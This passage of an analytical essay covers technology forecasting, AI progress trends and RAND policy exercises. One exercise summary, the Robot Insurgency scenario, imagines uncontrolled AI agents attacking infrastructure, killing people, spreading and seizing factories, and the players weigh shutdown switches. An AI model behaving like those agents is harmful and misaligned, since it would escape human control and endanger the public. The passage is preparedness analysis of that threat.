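Defense analysts also work for weeks, in teams, with supervisors who review the result. It's hard to say how this changes the effect. More time could reveal obstacles, or it could produce a more elaborate explanation and a firmer belief. Keysor and colleagues compared groups and individuals doing a premortem and found no significant difference in confidence, but with 43 students they could have missed a moderate difference. The effect can also outlast the task. Hirt and Markman cite one study in which people were still more confident a week later in theories they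 had explained, and others in which explaining an event changed later behavior.

Explaining the Expos' victory raised the average estimate from 46 to 69 percent, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. If explaining the nationalisation of a lab had the same effect, an analyst who started at 10 percent would move to roughly 22 percent. A cheap contingency plan is worth writing at either probability, so the bias would do no harm there. But a $1.5 billion program that would save $10 billion if the lab were nationalised is worth funding only above 15 percent, so the government could end up paying for it because the analyst had spent a week explaining the outcome.

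## Track records: how forward projections have fared

In the 1990s several American writers described the weapons and equipment that armies would have by 2020. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 of their forecasts, taken from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a Brookings book, an Army study and a war novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged which had come true. They gave full credit if anyone in a technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it in tests, put it on sale, or fielded it even as an experiment, and partial credit if the forecast was partly correct. The average score was 0.76 out of 1, which looks very good for predictions made 20 years or more ahead.

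An earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), found a far lower success rate. In that study, 38 or 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those that looked 11 years or more ahead. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies defined success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020, so a forecast that mortar rounds would be precision-guided would have passed even if the rounds had appeared in 2001.

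Forecasters can predict well what will exist and still get the timing wrong, as Danzig argued. Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods and found that quantitative ones, such as trend extrapolation, did best on dates, while expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually. That favours trend extrapolation for a defense analyst who worries about AGI in 2029 in particular, though a success rate of 14 percent at long range is too low to recommend any method strongly.

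There are also reasons to discount the 0.76. Kott and Perconti dropped forecasts that were too vague to judge and removed qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made" from the rest. They had no simple baseline method for comparison, so it's unclear how many of the 81 forecasts were easy. The set also contains contradictory forecasts, which a planner in 1999 would have had to choose between. For example, the novel put an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while the Brookings book predicted that no ground or air platform would have one.

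Forecasts about information did better than forecasts about physical effects. Forecasts about cyber warfare, sensing, and command and control averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles, and the gap is unlikely to be chance. Albright's study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap, with about 80 percent right in computing and communications and under half in other fields. Albright guessed that computing already had steady trends in 1967 for forecasters to follow. AI has had such trends too, which is some reason to expect better forecasts of AI than of lasers.

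Like most studies of its kind, the Army study did not count the technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. Kott and Perconti call this omission profound, and warn that a country that fails to anticipate a critical technology could face "a catastrophic surprise". The omission is especially serious for the question of abrupt change, because a forecaster could be right on all 81 statements and still have missed the one invention that decided a war.

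### How quickly errors grow

Trend extrapolation is easier to test, because anyone can apply it to old data. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with the costs of 53 technologies. They projected each technology's cost trend forward from a past year and compared the projection with the actual costs.

Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant average amount plus random noise with a standard deviation of K. An analyst estimates the average from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. In the simplest version, the expected squared error is

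K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term is future noise piling up. The second is the error in the estimated slope, which hardly matters next year but grows with the square of the distance. Taking the square root gives the typical size of the error, here in multiples of K:

| Years ahead | Trend fitted to 5 years | Trend fitted to 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
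| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

In the real data, noise in one year tended to carry over into the next, which made errors larger than this. They still grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the corrected theory predicts, so an analyst can estimate a projection's likely error in advance, provided the technology keeps behaving as it has.

The table seems to favour long windows, but the formula doesn't account for changes in the underlying rate. AI forecasters in 2025 who fitted all the data since 2019 got a worse answer than those who used a shorter window.

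Forecasters can also extrapolate costs from cumulative production instead of from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested this method and found that it often gives results similar to a plain time trend. The test took future production as known, but a real forecaster would have to predict it. Forecasts of AI from computing power have the same weakness. Even if the relationship between compute and capability held perfectly, the forecast date would be wrong if labs bought twice as many chips as expected.

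### How often trends jump

The research group AI Impacts searched 37 historical trends for sudden jumps, including trends in the height of buildings, the size of ships, the power of explosives and the temperature at which materials superconduct. Katja Grace describes the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). Ten events produced at least one jump equal to a hundred years or more of progress at the previous rate, under any reasonable reading of the earlier trend. They included the atomic bomb, for explosive power per unit of weight, and the first intercontinental ballistic missile, for the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic.

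About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied contained a large jump, but the team found many of the trends by asking the public and its own members for cases that seemed abrupt. It therefore treats that share as an upper bound on the chance that an ordinary trend contains a large jump. Over their whole histories, the trends averaged roughly one large jump per thousand years, or a 1 percent chance in any decade.

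That 1 percent shouldn't be applied to AI, and the way the team picked its trends is only one reason. A hundred-year jump is a sensible measure for slow trends like those in cathedrals, but it is too large for AI. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, even a ten-year jump is 17 doublings, and a model would have to go overnight from five-hour tasks to tasks that take a person more than 300 working years. A planner would care very much about a one-year jump, but AI Impacts didn't count jumps that small. The survey does establish that large jumps happen, including in weapons, and that they are rare enough for a smooth trend to be the right default.

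### Mathematics, 2021 to 2025

Early AI forecasts mostly underestimated progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict results on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7 percent. The actual score was 50.3 percent, close to the 52 percent that the forecasters had predicted for 2025. They also underestimated the score on a broad test of knowledge, predicting 57 percent when the actual score was 67.5 percent, but were slightly too high on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attacks.

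The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 80 subject experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. The superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score.

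One surprise proves little, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. But when the institute scored its four AI questions of this kind in 2025, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent. The same forecasters overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as green hydrogen. The superforecasters' general skill evidently didn't help them much with AI, and they were about as accurate as the experts over the whole set of near-term questions. The institute also found no link between accuracy on the near-term questions and how worried people were about the long term, so the scores can't be used to decide whose view of AGI to trust.

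The institute now runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys several hundred specialists. In the results published in late 2025, the experts on average gave a 23 percent chance to a "rapid" future by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Many of the panel's questions run to 2030 or 2040, so few can be scored yet. The panel will eventually be the best record of expert judgement on AI, because the same people answer repeatedly and commit to numbers.

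### The break in 2024

Extrapolating from trends was also unreliable in this period, because progress sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, so it can track progress after models max out any one of them. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began to grow 40 percent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and with the labs' heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards successful attempts.

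Progress accelerated. An analyst who had fitted the index up to April 2024 and projected it two years forward would have expected two years of progress, but the index advanced by 3.8 years' worth. Refitting the curve every few months would have made the error much smaller.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration in three of four metrics, but a single straight line was the best fit for the fourth. The fourth metric is built from WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs hadn't been training for such conditions. If so, AI progress sped up mainly where labs focused their training, and a military analyst whose problem looks more like WeirdML might have been right to keep using the old trend.

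### The time horizon in 2026

We can compare several trend projections with one expert's forecast for the year to November 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours at the start of that period, and by the end the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week. The projections below start from five hours and use doubling times that forecasters had already calculated in 2025.

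| Trend available in 2025 | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 (7 months) | 16 hours |
| 2024 only (185 days) | 20 hours |
| 2025 only (135 days) | 33 hours |
| Actual | about 40 hours |

The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra, who works at METR and has forecast AI for years, suspected that progress had sped up, so Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours and put a 20 percent chance on anything above 40. This expert forecast was more accurate than the long-run trend but less accurate than simply extrapolating from 2025.

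The short window's result in the table is less impressive than it looks, because nobody knew in advance that it was the one to use. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 also makes it harder to compare the start and end of the period. Still, three doublings in twelve months is one every four months, only slightly faster than the 2025 rate of one about every four and a half months. On this measure, the trend did not break again in 2026, and the acceleration was already in the data, though most people hadn't fully believed it.

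One release, Claude Opus 4.6, looked like a jump. It came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, when the seven-month trend would have given 6.4 hours. That estimate was half a year ahead of the trend, but its confidence interval was wide enough to include no change in the trend. An analyst who raised the alarm in February would have been right, but the evidence available then was too weak to support the conclusion.

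The result also depends on reliability. A reader commenting on *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons used to rise together but have recently stopped doing so. Anyone forecasting a system that has to work most of the time should therefore project the 80 percent series separately.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, after spending about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewing staff (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two years. A trend fitted to those two earlier years would have predicted the direction correctly but underestimated the gain by a full year of progress at the earlier pace.

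METR credited most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, but listed reasons the doubling might be overstated. The speed-up may apply only to tasks a computer can grade, or Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was. METR also noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

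In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's public chart and found that a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well. METR had rejected a jump alone. If the steeper slope covered the whole year, it would account for 1.63 of the two years' progress, and the jump would account for a little over four months. If it covered only the second half, the jump would account for about eight months. These are rough figures from a handful of points, but a mixture of jump and acceleration seems likelier than either alone, with acceleration probably the larger part.

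The cause of the 2024 break matters more for future projections. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun that year, argues that the break was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. The frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did, and coding agents may have had little to do with the later break.

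On that reading, an analyst should expect the new slope to hold until something else changes. If AI's own research caused the doubling, the slope should keep getting steeper. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Both projections fit the past data. METR saw the private data and leaned towards AI as the main cause, which is some evidence for that explanation, but an outsider can't check it. The dispute won't last long, because the two projections should be far apart by the end of 2027.

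Including the right mechanism in a model evidently doesn't guarantee the right date. The AI Futures Project models AI speeding up AI research, and its members expected this effect to appear, but their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls the size of the acceleration "very unexpected". Daniel Kokotajlo, until then the member with the shortest timelines, had given a 50 percent chance that AI would replace a leading lab's human researchers before 2029. After METR's assessment, all the members expected it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows down.

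### Pretraining loss

The sharpest break from trend in 2026 was in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw language model predicts text that was not in its training data, so lower is better. Outsiders had not seen these figures until November, when OpenAI published them for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

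At the new rate, nine months brings as much improvement as five years did at the old one. A trend fitted in 2024 or 2025 would have been useless for predicting this, but nobody outside OpenAI could have fitted one, because the company didn't release the series until nine months after the rate changed.

The factor of seven is uncertain. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on METR's later work from the Swedish news site Techkoll, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units partway through the series, and the test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. The change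 of units seems an unlikely cause, because it came with GPT-4o in 2024 and the curve bends in 2026.

A better objection concerns the flat part of the chart, where, by Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 in roughly those terms. If that is right, the old trend was abnormally slow and the new one is abnormally fast. Averaged over about four years, including nine months at the new rate, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, which is about twice the pre-2026 rate but far less than seven times it.

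The fit shows an acceleration. On gw's account, part of this is delayed catch-up, which should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but it's too soon to know. The fit also can't rule out a single jump in the spring, because two lines joined at a point would turn a jump into a steeper slope. OpenAI's next internal model, which METR left out of the fit, has a still lower loss, which is some evidence against the gains having arrived all at once.

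According to Techkoll, neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's shows a matching break in early 2026. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, and that gains there can raise benchmark scores while loss barely moves. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which published its loss curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the curve never went flat.

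This is a problem for anyone who wants to track AI progress with a single number. From 2023 to 2025, an analyst with access to OpenAI's loss curve would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, even though AI went from failing at olympiad mathematics to a gold-medal score in those years. In 2026, the same analyst would have seen progress accelerate sharply, while someone following the Epoch index would have seen the earlier trend continue. Analysts who report a break in the trend therefore need to specify which trend they mean.

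### FrontierMath

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of about 50 research-level mathematics problems. At its launch in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

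The change looks like a discontinuity if only the first and last scores are compared, but there were others in between. In November 2025 Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 19 percent. A straight line through the first two scores would have projected about 54 percent by September 2026. However, percentages can't follow a straight line for long, so a standard alternative is to project the odds of success. These rose by a factor of 4.5 in four months, from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 4.3. Ten more months of growth at that rate would bring the score to 91 percent.

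That forecast is startlingly good for one based on two data points, so it should be treated with some caution. Five percent of 50 problems is two or three problems, and the projection varies between about 85 and 95 percent depending on which it was. Epoch AI also revised the problem set. But no version of the calculation requires a sudden jump in ability. Models were improving steadily at problems of roughly this difficulty, and a threshold effect took them from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them. Progress may also have accelerated, since the odds of solving a problem rose faster after November 2025 than before, but the evidence for this is weak because a single problem changes the odds enormously when the score is near 100 percent.

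The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest may have made the straight-line mistake with MATH, expecting the score to rise only a few more points because it had risen only a few so far. Forecasters should expect a pass rate to rise slowly at first and then steeply, and shouldn't treat the steep rise as a change in AI. The benchmark also stops being useful very soon after the steep rise; Tier 4 lasted 14 months.

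### Trend lines against experts

Few AI questions have been forecast by both a simple projection and a group of experts and have since been resolved. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The best-known disagreement, over when human-level AI will arrive, is still open. Surveyed researchers gave a median of 2047, while models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s.

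Forecast revisions offer some indirect evidence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates for two definitions of AGI have moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. A good forecast should be as likely to move later as earlier, because forecasters who expect their next revision to bring the date forward should bring it forward now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters were slow to learn from evidence they already had, although a few big surprises could also have moved everyone together, since they all watch the same news.

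Taken with the scored questions, the record modestly favours extrapolation over unaided judgement for AI, mostly for forecasts a year or two ahead. Expert judgement did help in the time-horizon case, where Cotra correctly suspected a speed-up but adjusted too little for it. Forecasters seem to find the recent trend hard to believe even when it's the best guide they have, perhaps because its consequences sound absurd.

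Trend lines performed better on abrupt change in 2026 than their critics would have predicted, though the year wasn't a very severe test. A trend fitted to recent data roughly predicted the time horizon, and the right formula roughly predicted FrontierMath results. Extrapolation failed on Anthropic's pace and on OpenAI's pretraining, where the lab's internal work changed and outsiders learned of it months later. The record contains no clear case of a large discontinuity in AI. Trend lines by construction would not predict one, and nobody knows how well experts would.

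### The missing score for backcasts

None of these studies compares forward projections with backcasts. A superforecaster who gave an AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning the olympiad gold medal receives a penalty of about 0.95 on the usual scale, where zero is perfect and a 50 percent forecast gets 0.25. An analyst who assumed in 2022 that an AI had won the medal, and worked backward to how, gave no probability and so gets no score, but could easily be remembered as having predicted the win.

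Backcasting's lack of a bad record doesn't show that it does better than forward projection, because most backcasts from a rival's AGI or a nationalised lab make few claims that readers can check. *AI 2027* works forward and dates its events, so readers can grade it. Lovins's soft path was a backcast with dated numbers, and it did well on demand and badly on supply, about as one would expect from a forecast.

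Backcasts are hard to check partly because of their subject, rather than because of evasiveness. Suppose an agency writes 20 careful backcasts from separate outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of happening. On average one comes true, and if the outcomes are independent there is a 36 percent chance that none does. After ten years' work, the agency might have one case, or none, in which to check whether it described the right path. Forecasters who project a trend get a new result with every model release.

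Agencies could still score parts of a backcast. Some of its claims have dates, such as the claim that a rival must start building a data center by the middle of 2027, or that a signpost has a 60 percent chance of appearing even if the labs stay private. If analysts recorded a probability for each such step, they could check most of them within a few years, whether or not the end state ever arrived. They could also list each year's surprises and check whether any backcast on file had included them, which would give the count of missed technologies that Kott and Perconti wanted for forecasts.

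## Policy exercises that start from a crisis and return to the present

Backcasts seldom produce anything that can be scored, but a policy exercise at least records what people chose once they had accepted an outcome. RAND has run such exercises, called "The Day After", since the early 1990s. A group of officials and experts starts in the middle of a crisis, advises the president, and then returns to the present to decide what would have prevented it. RAND now uses a version of the method for AGI in which the return to the present is now optional.

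### The nuclear exercises

Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe an early application, which the US Air Force sponsored. It asked how the United States should respond as more countries acquired nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Each exercise had three steps:

1. On "the Day Of", the team faces a critical change in the nuclear status quo, such as a new nuclear power brandishing its weapons.
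2. On "the Day After", someone has used a nuclear weapon in the same crisis.
3. On "the Day Before", the team goes back to a time months or years before the crisis and chooses policies that would make it less likely or limit the damage.

Groups of 6 to 12 people played the president's advisers. They met as officials might just before a National Security Council meeting with the president, and they wrote the president a decision memo at every step. Each of the four series of exercises had its own scenario: the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and a nuclear war in South Asia. In all, 239 people took part, some in more than one series.

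The third step makes this a limited backcast. RAND had already written the story of how the crisis came about, so the teams supplied only the policies to adopt now.

RAND considered several other ways to find out what Washington's defense experts thought. A review of published work would have covered only the few who publish, and long interviews would have taken too much time. A questionnaire would have made views easy to compare, but the researchers could not draw a random sample, worried that percentages would look more precise than they were, and knew the answers would depend on the wording. They also considered two-sided games, with a second group playing the new nuclear power. Events might then have differed from game to game, making the teams' strategies hard to compare, and running the games would have distracted the researchers from watching the players.

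The objection about wording also applies to RAND's own method, since a scenario is much like a survey question several pages long. Because a Day After exercise leaves out the second side, the adversary does what the script requires, and nobody finds out whether a real one would. The adversary also doesn't react to the policies the teams choose on the Day Before, whereas a real rival might well hide its program or speed it up.

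When the scenario threatened important American interests, as in Korea and the Middle East, most teams favored military action, preferably without nuclear weapons. In the Soviet and South Asian scenarios, the teams mostly wanted to stay out, and many doubted that they could justify intervention to the public merely to preserve the norm against nuclear use. These findings would have been useful to a planner who had assumed that Washington would step in to stop any nuclear war. Many participants also concluded that policy should concentrate on keeping such crises from becoming possible, although the scenarios were about the crises themselves. Some took seriously the "virtual abolition" of nuclear weapons, in which the nuclear powers would give up all but a handful.

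Millot and colleagues write that they "cannot and do not claim that our findings have statistical relevance". They do claim to have found the major schools of thought in Washington. That claim is more plausible, because even the smallest series had 46 participants. If the participants were typical and one person in ten in Washington held some view, the chance that nobody in the series held it would be less than 1 percent (0.9^46).

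The participants weren't quite typical, however. RAND staff were the largest group, at 39 people, followed by 32 from the Air Staff (the Air Force's headquarters). Together they were 30 percent of all participants and more than half of those in the Korea series. This is relevant when weighing the study's advice for the Air Force, which includes the judgement that air power is "uniquely suited" to the missions that the exercises implied, though that judgement may be correct.

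The Soviet series came closest to later events. Its participants discussed three possible outcomes for the weapons outside Russia and warned that Ukraine might want security guarantees before giving its weapons up. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give them up in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. But the exercises gave no probabilities, so this doesn't count as a successful forecast, and they shouldn't be faulted because none of the four imagined nuclear attacks has happened.

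### Cyberspace in 1995

RAND next applied the method to information warfare, a subject on which almost nobody had experience. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise about a conflict, set around the year 2000, between Iran and the United States and its allies. The scenario focused on a threat to Saudi Arabia and included attacks on computer networks. Senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries took part. RAND ran the exercise six times in five months, revising it along the way.

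Participants took the threat more seriously the longer they debated it, and this may have been because they were learning. Few generals in 1995 knew how much military traffic went over commercial telephone networks, and a telephone executive at the same table could tell them. If so, their increased concern was a rational response to new information, and sharing such information is a major purpose of exercises.

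It could also be the explanation effect, since spending several hours on how an attack would unfold might make one seem more likely even if nobody learned anything. The two are hard to tell apart afterward, but they should affect people's worries differently. A general who has learned that the networks are weak should worry more about criminals, accidents and every hostile country. If the general only worries more about an Iranian attack during a Gulf crisis, that looks more like the effect of having imagined one. RAND had no comparison group that debated something else for the same length of time, and it kept changing the exercise, so the six runs can't show which explanation is right.

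Sean Lawson, a critic of these exercises, points out that in the war with Iran that has now come, thirty years later, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. This is a fair reason to doubt that the participants' growing alarm was in proportion to the threat. But it's only one war, and it came long after the date in the scenario. American networks may also be better defended because people took the exercises seriously.

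### The AGI exercises

The Day After AGI exercises began in spring 2025. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In the runs they report, the players are cabinet-level members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss options from their imaginary staffs. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. RAND keeps the format light so that it can run each scenario many times with different kinds of people.

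| Scenario | Runs | The crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months; a US company then says it has got there |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while others race to acquire similar weapons |
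| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | Advanced AI causes severe economic disruption |

The series also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, presents them as a source of structured feedback for a policy field that is still largely speculative, and borrows the idea of feedback from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. The comparison is a little generous, because the players get their feedback from a script and from one another rather than from real conditions, as a thermostat does.

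The Two Moonshots exercise is about an AGI lead, but neither turn gives China one. In the first turn, players have intelligence about what China intends to do. In the second, an American company claims that it has crossed a threshold and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players first wanted to know whether the technical claims were true, and that they wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first brings a lasting advantage. That seems a good use of an exercise, because the government would have to check a lab's claims in many futures, including those in which the claims are false.

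The players disagreed about almost everything that followed. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those more concerned with AI safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who thought the first mover would win wanted the government to respond so fast that it would have to bypass its normal procedures.

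On this evidence, the players brought their expectations to the scenario and acted on them. They held different views despite being given the same script, which is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that exercises tie people to a particular outcome. It's less reassuring that two hours of discussion apparently didn't resolve the question of first-mover advantage, on which most of their advice depended. The summary doesn't record whether anyone changed their mind.

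Robot Insurgency has the most detailed results. In the first turn, an attack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are occurring around the world. The players don't know who is responsible. A week later they learn that AI agents did it, that the agents are spreading and seizing factories, and that their goals are unknown.

In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should deploy forces to prevent a Chinese move on Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want China in a broad coalition against them. If the culprit was a runaway AI, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilize against China while asking for its cooperation, so the players wanted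 the ability to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly and a back channel to Beijing that both sides had set up in advance. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

Smith and colleagues list other gaps. The players didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They doubted that the government could shut down selected robots and vehicles without shutting down all of them. They wanted to counterattack in the second turn but didn't know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two runs that discussed public messaging, some players wanted citizens to help by destroying dangerous machines, and others thought this would wreck equipment the country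 would need for its recovery.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, who gave first priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Surveillance would also help against a natural pandemic, so that recommendation doesn't depend much on whether anyone ever builds a virus with AI. Participants disagreed more about measures specific to AI, including whether restricting the models is more useful than acting against particular groups that might misuse them.

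The economic games are the largest set. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Their agreement about rapid displacement is not strong evidence, because RAND designed the games to model AI that causes profound economic disruption, so that outcome was largely built in. The players themselves contributed the judgement that unemployment insurance and similar programs couldn't cope, and officials and employers may know a good deal about that.

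### Does the Day Before survive?

In the 1993 exercises, every team went back to the Day Before and wrote a memo about it. According to Smith and colleagues, teams in the AGI exercises backcast only "in some iterations". The standard format ends after the second turn, when the facilitator asks the players to look back on their initial response. In Robot Insurgency, the players had made that response one week earlier in game time, so reviewing it was very different from asking what the government should have done two years earlier.

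At least two of the four Robot Insurgency runs included a backcast. The players considered requiring shutdown switches in robots, vehicles and other networked machines. Some wanted the switches built physically into the machines, because a switch that works over the network might be useless once an attacker controls the network. Others worried about civil rights and security, and about whether the government could work with so many manufacturers. Returning to the present meant that players had to think about who would install the switches and who else might use them, which they could have ignored if they were only managing the crisis.

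The summaries of Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the economic games don't mention a return to the Day Before. All of the exercises still produce recommendations for the present, but the work of deriving them has mostly moved from the players to RAND's analysts, who do it afterwards. Notetakers record the information, capabilities and plans that players wanted during the crisis, and the analysts turn these into lists of things to develop now.

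This matters because the analysts drew up their lists without a budget. A team writing a Day Before memo would have to recommend some policies over others and defend the choice to an imaginary president. Players in Robot Insurgency asked for seven main capabilities and five playbooks, and they did not have to say which they would give up. An exercise without the third step rehearses a response to a crisis but is not a backcast.

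The format leaves little room for the missing step. Divided equally, a two-hour session gives each of sixteen participants seven and a half minutes, minus time for briefings. RAND chose short sessions to reach more people, and senior officials would probably not come for a whole day. RAND could still drop the second turn from some runs and use that hour for the Day Before.

RAND has also worked backward from desired outcomes. In June 2024, it held a workshop with the Long Run Institute that combined normative backcasting with lessons from history to consider how AI might change society (RAND, 2025). The AGI exercises are closer to emergency drills, so an agency that wants to know how to reach a good outcome would learn more from the workshop's approach.

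The exercises assume abrupt change without explaining it, so a scenario can give a company AGI overnight. But RAND also tells the players to assume that technology and geopolitics haven't otherwise changed much in the intervening 12 to 18 months. The players therefore face one dramatic breakthrough in a world where the defenders' AI, the economy and the rival's models are mostly unchanged. At the 2025 doubling time of 135 days, however, AI's time horizon would grow about 6.5 times in 12 months and about 17 times in 18. RAND's assumption keeps the exercise simple enough for two hours, but it probably makes the government look more helpless in some respects, and safer in others, than it would be.

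### Threatcasting

In threatcasting, participants also work backward from a crisis, but they write the crisis themselves. The futurist Brian David Johnson and the Army officer Natalie Vanatta used the method at the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point. A workshop begins with research on technical, social, economic and cultural trends, usually presented in short talks by experts. Small groups use this research to write a story, set about ten years ahead, in which a particular person in a particular place experiences a threat.

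Each group then works backward from its story. It looks for "gates", which are actions that governments, companies or armed forces could take to disrupt the threat, reduce its effects or recover from it. It also looks for "flags" (another name for signposts), which are events outside the defenders' control that would show the threat was approaching. Finally, the group sets milestones for what defenders should have done a few years from now and a few years after that. The organisers compare the groups' stories and look for patterns.

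One application to AI was *Information Disorder Machines*, a 2019 report from the Threatcasting Lab at Arizona State University, which Johnson directs. It described adversaries who use AI to automate disinformation and adapt it to each individual in real time, even in attacks on an enormous scale. Within a few years language models could write tailored text very cheaply, so the technical part of the story was well chosen. But experts were already discussing the trend in 2019, so the workshop deserves credit for drawing attention to a real possibility, not for discovering it.

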